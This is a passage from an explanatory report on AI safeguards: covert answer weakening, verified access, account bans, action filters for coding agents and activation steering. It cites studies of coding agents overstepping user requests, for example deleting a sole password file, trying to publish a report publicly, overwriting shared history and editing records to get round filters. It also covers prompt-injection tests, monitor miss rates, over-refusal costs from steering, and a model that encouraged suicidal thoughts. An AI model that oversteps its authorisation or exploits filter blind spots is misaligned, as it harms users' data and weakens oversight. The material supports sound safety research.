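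Covertly weakening answers also affects people whose requests the operator never flags. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was within its rights to use visible filters, even sensitive ones, but that he could no longer trust Fable in his own field. Any disappointing answer about training a model might have been deliberately weakened. Users therefore had reason to double-check far more than 0.03% of the traffic.

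No one outside Anthropic could check the 0.03% figure either. Users can't report an error they don't know about, so the operator loses one way to discover its false positives. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, adds that a company could apply hidden changes to a particular political group or a single person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. It also argues that the safeguard contradicted Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which call for the model to be open about any way it is failing to help. Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed changes of this kind and to apply their published standards to the whole system, not just the trained model.

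The people Anthropic most wanted to slow down were probably also the best able to notice that an answer had been restricted. A rival laboratory can run the same task on several models and compare the results, while a student or a small company usually accepts the answer without checking it. On balance, the narrower reach did not justify the secrecy. Anthropic could have told users that it had restricted an answer without saying what triggered the restriction, which would have kept some protection against probing.

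Notifying users of the fallback made the safeguard visible but did not answer an objection to the restriction's aim. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, complained that Anthropic could still use its best model to develop AI while hindering others who tried. Anthropic defended the restriction partly on national security grounds, because it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. That reason applies to only some of the people who work on frontier models.

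### Verified access

An operator can reduce false positives among specialists by finding out who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers of the company's programme for security work, which was updated in October 2026.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
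| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None set |

Each tier includes versions of the less restricted Mythos. Some activities, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, remain forbidden to everyone. Anthropic warns that approved users may still find some permitted work blocked.

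An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its registration details and confirm that it has certain security controls. For Red Team Access, it must also provide evidence of competence, such as recognised certifications or a redacted test report. An outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, but Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

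A two-day wait is reasonable for planned work but long during a break-in, so a security team needs to apply before it has an emergency. Most members also have to let Anthropic retain their data. For a firm that tests its clients' defences, that data could include a list of the clients' weaknesses.

The programme excludes people on Claude's free plan, and freelance testers can't get Red Team Access. A small firm without an industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers. These rules keep out fake companies, but they also favour established firms over new ones that may be just as competent.

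Some people also reach the programme because a safeguard flagged them by mistake. Anthropic says everyday secure development doesn't require verification, but ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a developer who asked Claude to look for security problems in the developer's own product. Claude found a flaw, but the safeguards stopped it from making the one-line fix. The developer objected to the wait, the ID check and the data retention, and used open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 to confirm and fix the flaw. This is one angry account, but it illustrates how offering an exemption can shift the burden of a false positive onto the user.

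OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber initially let anyone logged in use GPT-5.3-Codex's high-risk security abilities by default, subject to monitoring, and required only frequent users to verify their identity. This was easier for occasional users, but it let an unverified attacker make some progress before the system reacted. Verified users could do work such as penetration testing and reverse-engineering malware, but they could still lose access if they repeatedly sought help with harmful actions.

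OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that restrictions had created friction for people acting in good faith. By April, the scheme let vetted researchers use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests. OpenAI says the conditions for individuals now include hardware security keys. Approval covers a particular person or project and does not automatically extend to the most specialised models.

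At Fable's launch, Anthropic planned to let a small number of researchers from life-science organisations use it without the biology and chemistry blocks. The cybersecurity blocks would stay in place, which limits the exemption to the field where the researchers need it. Capable scientists outside the chosen organisations would still face all the blocks, though their questions may be identical.

### An exemption that left no record

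Identity checks don't reveal what approved people will do later, so exempting them from blocking is much safer if the operator keeps monitoring their use. Anthropic exempted its contractors without this monitoring. About 50,000 people used its platforms for giving feedback on models, and they generated 133 million exchanges while the biological weapons classifiers were off.

The gap came from a setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both blocking and logging, so no one reviewed flagged exchanges, The Next Web reported. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop a would-be weapon maker. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

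Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the affected period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate tests of the models' safety. These results make widespread misuse unlikely, but the search could miss a carefully disguised request, and it came too late to block answers people had already received.

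The contractors had a legitimate need, because people can't test a model's dangerous behaviour if a filter hides it. But they did not all need the same access, and none needed logging turned off. Anthropic could have limited the exemption to people testing biological risks and kept recording what they did. The verification programmes handle this better, since they tie access to a named person or organisation and normally keep data for review.

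### Account bans and appeals

A ban affects every later request, as well as the one that was flagged. OpenAI's system card calls action against accounts "relatively coarse-grained", and on its API one user's behaviour can affect an entire company. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that if a business doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier, suspicious activity may lead OpenAI to suspend the whole organisation's access to the model. If the business does provide identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the user involved, after warnings and a human review. A business that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

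Users need to know what they are accused of doing to appeal effectively. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a customer complained that OpenAI's warning gave too little information to identify the activity behind it. An exact explanation would help an attacker avoid detection, but naming the date and the general policy would reveal much less and still let an honest user explain what they were doing.

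Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. The 2024 figures come from an archived version of its transparency page, and the early 2025 figures come from a later version. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources* reproduces the figures for late 2025. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as share of appeals | Overturned as share of bans |
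|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |

Anthropic does reverse some bans on appeal, and the number of reversals is a rough minimum for the mistakes it recognises. The reversals don't give the error rate, because in late 2025 there was only about one appeal for every 28 bans. If Anthropic had wrongly banned the other users as often as it reversed bans on appeal, it would have made about 47,000 mistaken bans, compared with the 1,700 it reversed.

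Either number could be far off. People running networks of fake accounts may not bother to appeal, in which case mistaken bans are less common among users who don't appeal. But an honest user may move to another company instead of appealing, and Anthropic may wrongly reject some appeals. The two counts also may not match exactly, because an appeal can concern a ban from an earlier period.

The totals also cover violations of every kind, so readers can learn almost nothing from them about mistakes in biology or cybersecurity. A monitor could be accurate on spam, which may account for a large share of bans, and still wrongly flag virologists very often.

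Anthropic could estimate how often its bans are mistaken by having reviewers who don't know the original decision re-examine a random sample of bans in each category, including bans that nobody appealed. Some cases would remain unresolved. The company could not establish whether the five biology researchers whose accounts it banned were doing legitimate work, and a second reviewer with the same evidence might not be able to either.

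## Filters on the actions of AI agents

An operator can intervene on an agent much more narrowly than by banning an account, because the agent proposes each step before the surrounding software carries it out. An action filter checks these proposals and can deny one while the task continues.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The filter denied that step and prompted the user to decide what to do next. A chat filter rarely has such a mild option, because blocking an answer denies the user what they asked for, whereas an agent can often reach the same goal by another route.

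These filters mostly deal with overeager agents, which do more than the user asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on harmless tasks that left room to overstep. In one task, the user wants a folder of five files tidied, and one file holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted that file. Across 500 tasks, agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in products that let them act freely, and in 0.2% to 4.5% in a product that stops to ask for permission. Every task contained a trap, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower. Forbidding all deletions would have saved the passwords but made tidying impossible, whereas a filter can deny one deletion and allow the rest.

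### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented filter of this kind. It became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions run without a check. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run unchecked. So do commands the user has already allowed, unless the user's rule is so broad that it would let any code run. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the check, because programmers normally keep a history of these files and can review or undo the changes.

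All other actions, including web requests, changes outside the project and shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system), go to a classifier. Its first stage gives a single yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. The design resembles the two-stage screening of chat traffic described earlier.

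The second stage checks the action against more than twenty rules about what to block, then against a short list of exceptions, and finally against what the user asked for. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. The agent's arguments therefore can't cause a bad decision, and instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page don't reach the classifier. But the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a particular computing job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

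### The published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

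The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. Whether it is worth using depends on how common and how harmful those actions are. If one in 1,000 checked actions is dangerous, then over a million actions the second stage prevents about 81,000 false blocks and allows about 104 more dangerous actions. At that rate, it is worth using if a missed action is, on average, less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. Deleting a company's live database is much worse than that, which supports Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

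The 17% is the most informative figure in the table because it comes from actions Claude really attempted. It is also the least certain, since with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

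### How errors add up

A false-positive rate of 0.4% sounds small, but an agent may take hundreds of steps in one session. If each harmless action has an independent chance f of a false block, the chance of at least one false block in n actions is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 0.4%, this comes to about 33% over 100 actions and 55% over 200. With the first stage alone, f is 8.5%, and the figure would reach 59% after ten actions.

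False blocks probably cluster in fewer sessions than they would if they were independent, because a classifier that misjudges one command is likely to misjudge the next one like it. At Gusto, a payroll-software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, whether correct or not. If false blocks were independent, they alone would produce that figure in sessions of only 26 checked actions.

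Errors also add up across rules, because a false positive on any one rule is enough to stop an action. Beno (2026) tested small, fast models that score each action against 23 rules at once in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*. When each rule was a one-sentence definition, Jev 1.14 had a false-positive rate of 2.49% per rule. If errors were independent across rules, that rate would interrupt about 44% of harmless actions, but Jev interrupted 30.6% of them.

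Adding examples of what each rule did and did not cover cut these interruptions to 4.8% and raised the share of hazards that Jev detected from 89.3% to 98.2%. Beno works for a company that is developing such a filter. Language models wrote the test actions, and many of them were harmless but resembled dangerous ones, so the interruption rate would probably be lower in ordinary work.

### Denying a step without ending the task

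A 200-step task has only a 45% chance of avoiding a false block, so ending the session at every false block would stop more than half of such tasks. In auto mode, a denied agent instead receives the reason for the denial and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic reports that the agent usually needs one retry after a false positive. The harm from acting on a harmless item (c in the earlier formula) is therefore very small, so the filter can reasonably deny actions that are probably fine. At the assumed rate of one dangerous action in 1,000, only about one denial in six would be correct.

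After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and returns the decisions to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. Random false blocks would almost never trigger these limits. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 200 actions would average less than one false block, and the chance that any given three consecutive actions would all be falsely blocked is about one in 16 million. A session that reaches a limit therefore probably has either an agent that keeps attempting something dangerous or a classifier that is consistently wrong about that kind of work, and a person is well placed to tell which.

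OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar filter called Auto-review. Its limits are three consecutive denials or ten denials in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The user can also approve a denied action for a single retry, which corrects one mistake without loosening the filter for later actions.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Auto-review denied seven of 10,000 sampled actions inside OpenAI. The agent found a safer route after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

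A tool could also let every action run and undo the bad ones afterwards. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, which shows the agent a summary of its changes and leaves it to reverse them. On one set of tasks, 21.2% of runs ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no safeguard. The difference is small, but some actions can't be undone, such as sending out a password.

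### Filters compared with human approval

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve most commands and edits. According to Anthropic, users accept 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would accept nearly all of them, and the high acceptance rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read some requests more closely than others.

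Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading approval prompts after seeing too many of them. Some users respond by turning the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31 of the 105, including some of the same 80, prompts contributed by showing a command without making its effects clear, so even a careful reader could have approved it.

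To compare people with the filter, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. In 800 cases the filter blocked a command that the tester had approved, while the reverse happened six times. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

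This is strong evidence that people who click through prompts catch very little, but weaker evidence about an engineer guarding their own database. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier that recognises danger well but misjudges consent. The experiment did not compare how often people and the filter block harmless commands. Anthropic sells the filter and commissioned the study, so it had an interest in the result. It has also acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

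Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found people much more alert than Anthropic did. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Each prompt described its action in plain language, and the session was too short to cause much fatigue. These two conditions may explain most of the difference.

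A second group in Yan's study saw prompts only for actions that a model had flagged for review. This cut the number of prompts from 18 to ten, and the group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. With 34 people in one group and 44 in the other, the difference in blocking rates may be due to chance. The model had flagged all seven overreaching actions, so a person had approved every one that went ahead. A filter that only decides when to ask for approval therefore can't stop overreach that people approve.

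A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They blocked about 40% of all overreach, less than either of the other groups.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

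People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may be saving their attention for when the work seems to be going wrong.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

The best independent test of auto mode gave much worse results than Anthropic's own test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Each request came with an exact list of what the agent was allowed to touch. They then judged every action that changed something.

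| Actions | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that it did not check | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

Ji and colleagues made the cases deliberately ambiguous. The wording of the requests ranged from naming one job exactly to remarking that some old jobs "could use attention". A request might cover one target or a range of them, on a test system or a live one. Other people's jobs had names very similar to the user's, so an agent could cancel the wrong job with a command that looked just like the correct one. The classifier often couldn't tell the two apart because it doesn't see the results of the agent's searches.

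Requests like these are rare in ordinary coding sessions, where far fewer than 142 in every 253 actions are unauthorised. Ji and colleagues say their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which covers agents overstepping by accident in normal work. The 81% is better read as the miss rate on a particularly hard kind of request. The filter is likely to give little protection when someone vaguely asks an agent to tidy up a shared system.

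Much of the 81% miss rate comes from actions the classifier doesn't check. It skips edits inside the project folder, which is where the test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited these records directly, and those edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. Exempting edits makes sense for program code, which a programmer can restore, but less sense when an edit deletes someone's data.

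The filter was also stricter when the stakes were higher. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% on low-impact systems to 74.7% on high-impact ones, but the share of authorised actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. It blocked 13 of 40 authorised attempts to restart services. Overall, agents completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without it.

The test covered one model in April, with one run per request, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the user's environment. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding work, this and other changes cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. The changes may not help as much with vague requests, which are a different problem. A clear request may help more than a better filter. In tests that Qu and colleagues ran without the filter, Claude Code never overstepped when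 the request stated what the user consented to, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when they removed that statement.

### Other filters and better evidence

Codex's Auto-review checks fewer actions than auto mode because it relies more on a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can work freely but can't reach the network or change files outside it. In OpenAI's sample, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests to go outside it. Even if every denial had been a mistake, the false-positive rate would have been about 0.9% of those requests, or 0.07% of all actions. At 0.07% per action, the chance of at least one denial in 200 actions is about 13%.

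In Trębacz and colleagues' tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. Auto mode's 17% miss rate isn't directly comparable, because it comes from real incidents and each company wrote its own test. OpenAI's sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, since Auto-review doesn't check what the agent does there.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 scenarios in which outside content was designed to redirect the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The filter explains little of Claude's result, because an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the filter off. Auto-review made a larger difference, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it.

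All of these filters judge an action mainly by its text, which may not show what the action will do. The same standard command to clear out old files and rebuild a program can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on instructions stored in the project. Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A language model then reads a short report of the changes and decides whether to keep them or restore the earlier state.

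The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which a routine command destroys a file that the user wanted to keep, and 102 safe tasks with the same requests and commands. The same reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks when it had only the conversation, and 1.0% when it also had the report. Harm in the dangerous tasks fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. When Caper replaced the built-in check in Claude Code, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and false blocks fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made the decisions in both versions, so the 62.7% does not measure auto mode with Anthropic's own classifier.

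Caper's results come from its developers, who also built this set of tasks. The method works only for effects that stay inside the isolated copy, so it can't test a payment or an email. For commands it can test, the median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. For an operator that can accept this delay, Caper is a less restrictive option than a stricter text filter, because it reduces harm and blocks less legitimate work.

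## Steering a model's internal activations

The filters described so far check the model's inputs or outputs without intervening in the model itself. Activation steering changes the model's behavior by altering its internal activations while it runs. It needs no retraining, and an operator can adjust its strength or switch it off immediately.

### How steering works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer passes to the next a list of numbers, called activations, that represent what the model has computed so far. Meta's Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers.

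To steer a behaviour, researchers first look for a direction in these numbers that goes with it. They run the model on two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and record the activations at the same layer. For refusal, the sets are prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, as *AlphaSteer* (2025) explains. The direction v is the difference between the two averages:

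v = average(h⁺) − average(h⁻),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations from the two sets. Whatever the sets have in common, such as ordinary grammar, roughly cancels out. While the model runs, the operator then replaces the activations h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) before a refusal and (1, 1) before an answer. Then v would be (2, 0), and steering with α = 0.5 would change (2, 4) to (3, 4). A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", directions of this kind for character traits, which could suppress a trait that a model has picked up from later training.

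Real directions, unlike (2, 0), usually change most of the 4,096 numbers a little. The model also uses some of those numbers for other purposes, so side effects are likely.

The value of α means little by itself. In Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, an α of 2.5 made Llama 3 8B refuse nearly everything, while Google's Gemma 2 9B needed 100. To compare strengths across models, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the usual length of the activations:

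η = |α| · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖.

The best layers to intervene on also vary between models. In Raj's tests, they were layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 and layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

### What a stronger dose costs

The clearest published example of dose comes from an early experiment on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found their direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token. One of its 24,576 features was active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Clamping that feature (holding it at a fixed high value) adds a multiple of one direction to the activations, much as αv does.

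The table shows the effect of two clamp values, and of a written instruction telling the model to consider safety before it replied.

| Measure | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts not refused | 41.7% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 30.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
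| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The first clamp setting prevents about as many harmful answers per hundred harmful prompts as it adds refusals per hundred harmless ones. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 is a much worse trade-off, since it prevents another 5 harmful answers per hundred harmful prompts but adds 28 wrongful refusals per hundred harmless ones. It also lowers the model's score on the general-knowledge test to near the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

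O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model never refused in the knowledge and mathematics tests but gave more wrong answers. On the knowledge test, it also became much more likely to choose option C. Users would get no warning, as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

When misuse is rare, only preventing very serious harm could justify these losses. At the base rate used earlier, 10 harmful exchanges in a million, the lower clamp would stop about three harmful answers per million exchanges. It would also cause about 100,000 extra errors if the other exchanges were all questions as hard as those in the knowledge test.

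When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead, the model's scores could fall even further, so the damage didn't come from making the model more cautious. In one reply, the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal also lowered its general-knowledge score, from 68.0% to 59.1%.

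The written instruction barely reduced the model's abilities and worked about as well as the higher clamp against attacks spread over several turns, but it stopped far fewer single harmful prompts. Steering would therefore pass the necessity test only if the instruction left more risk than the operator's limit allowed.

### One control for all kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues tested whether a more carefully chosen direction could make a model refuse crime planning but not harmless questions about crime. They compared 11 directions, each taken from a different kind of request that a model should decline or tends to decline wrongly, such as hate speech, legal advice, incomplete questions, or harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The directions differed, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

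Yet all 11 directions had much the same effect on what Gemma 2 9B refused. The averages below are calculated from the published results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Strength (α) | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Range for harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 23% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 96% | 55% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 99% | 86% | 47–100% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 97% | 88–100% |

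Moving from the first steering strength to the second gained two points on harmful prompts and lost 32 on harmless ones. At medium strengths, the directions differ mainly in how quickly they make the model refuse everything.

These figures are less useful for judging whether a weak dose is worthwhile. Joad and colleagues built the test so that an unsteered model should refuse half of each group, but in their results the unsteered Llama model refused 44% of one group and 26% of the other. The changes between doses are therefore more reliable than any comparison with no steering.

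The choice of direction mostly changes the wording of the refusal. Steering Gemma along one direction produced the reply that it was only a machine, while steering it along another produced the reply that it didn't understand the question. Joad and colleagues trace the common effect to a core of internal features that all 11 kinds of refusal share. Choosing a direction therefore gives an operator little control over which users the model refuses.

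### Side effects on other abilities

Newer work has looked for steering strengths that change a behaviour without much loss elsewhere. Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, in both directions, for a total of 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj chose the most effective strength whose likely loss on three ability tests stayed within a set limit, then tested that same strength on new questions.

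With a budget of one percentage point, the method allowed no steering in 32 of the 56 cases. Of the other 24, only nine still worked and stayed within budget on the new questions. With a three-point budget, 40 of 55 cases succeeded. Some of the failures under the one-point budget may reflect strict statistics rather than real damage.

The three-point settings also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test that wasn't used to choose the strengths, by an average of 10.24 points. Raj used only 64 questions, so most of the individual falls could be chance, but the average suggests that a strength that seems harmless on a few tests may still reduce performance on others.

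The intended effects also did not always carry over from multiple-choice questions to ordinary writing. Steering towards refusal lowered the models' average refusal score from 2.62 to 2.51 on a scale of 0 to 4. Steering towards hallucination (made-up facts) and steering away from it both increased it.

Steering also compares poorly with prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, mostly forms of steering, for bringing a chosen topic into the answers of two Gemma 2 models. No form of steering did this better than a generated prompt without causing more side effects, averaged over 11 measures of language quality, ability and safety.

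The simplest method, the difference between averages, did much worse than prompting. On the smaller Gemma, it raised the topic score by 0.31 and lowered the relevance of answers by 0.27, both on a scale of 0 to 2. The prompt raised the topic score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. Methods that learn their intervention through training generally did better than simple averaging. The result is weaker evidence about safeguards, because prompts are good at getting a model to mention a topic, and an attacker may be able to persuade a model to ignore a prompt.

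Yang and colleagues then tried prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The simple method introduced the topic just as effectively as before, but the loss of relevance grew to 0.61 and the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58. An operator who tested only in English would have missed more than half of the damage to users writing in those languages.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) warns that a steering strength set in single-turn chat can be badly off when the same model runs as an agent.

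Operators can't easily work out side effects from the steering directions alone. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Steering one behaviour could strengthen a second, even when steering the second weakened the first. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of these effects. The study's forecasting method ranks likely side effects better than similarity does, which could help an operator decide what to test first.

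### Steering only when a condition holds

Much of this damage falls on people whose requests have nothing to do with the behaviour. Conditional steering tries to spare them. In Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, a second direction c represents a type of request, such as harmful ones, and works as a switch:

h′ = h + f(s) · αv.

Here s measures how closely the activations align with c. The function f is 1 if s passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so a request that fails the condition goes through unchanged.

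The method raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3% in Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with little safety training, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. In a small version of Qwen 1.5, refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% for harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% for harmless ones. Unconditional steering made the models refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike.

These are good results for such a simple switch, but the harmless prompts were easy, because they were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, rather than questions that merely sound dangerous. Even so, refusals rose by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points in the three models with published figures, whereas Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of live traffic.

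The condition is in effect a monitor, so setting its threshold involves the same trade-off as for any other monitor. Lee and colleagues also built rules that made a model answer only one kind of request and refuse all others. These rules worked better for hate speech, which differs more from other requests, than for legal opinions. Dangerous and harmless biology requests are even more alike, so conditional steering would probably work poorly where operators most need precision.

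Later methods vary the steering smoothly instead of switching it on or off. According to *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), AlphaSteer learns an input-dependent transformation meant to shrink the added vector almost to zero on harmless prompts.

Another way to limit steering is to apply it to only part of the text. *CounterSteer* (2026) defends agents against instructions hidden in material that their tools fetch, such as web pages. It is always on, and it suppresses the model's tendency to treat that material as commands. The more capable open models kept 93–100% of their usefulness on harmless tasks, but kept less when they had to reason about the steered text.

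### Capping a component at its normal range

Capping also leaves some activations unchanged, but the choice depends on the model's behavior instead of the user's request. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average when the model responded as its usual helpful assistant. The resulting direction measures how much the model is acting like that assistant.

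In long conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI, models drifted away from their usual persona without anyone trying to jailbreak them. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Capping sets a minimum, τ, for the assistant component:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

With v scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is h's component along v. If that component is above τ, the last term is zero and h doesn't change. If it is 2 below τ, the formula adds 2v, which raises the component to τ. Lu and colleagues applied the formula at 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

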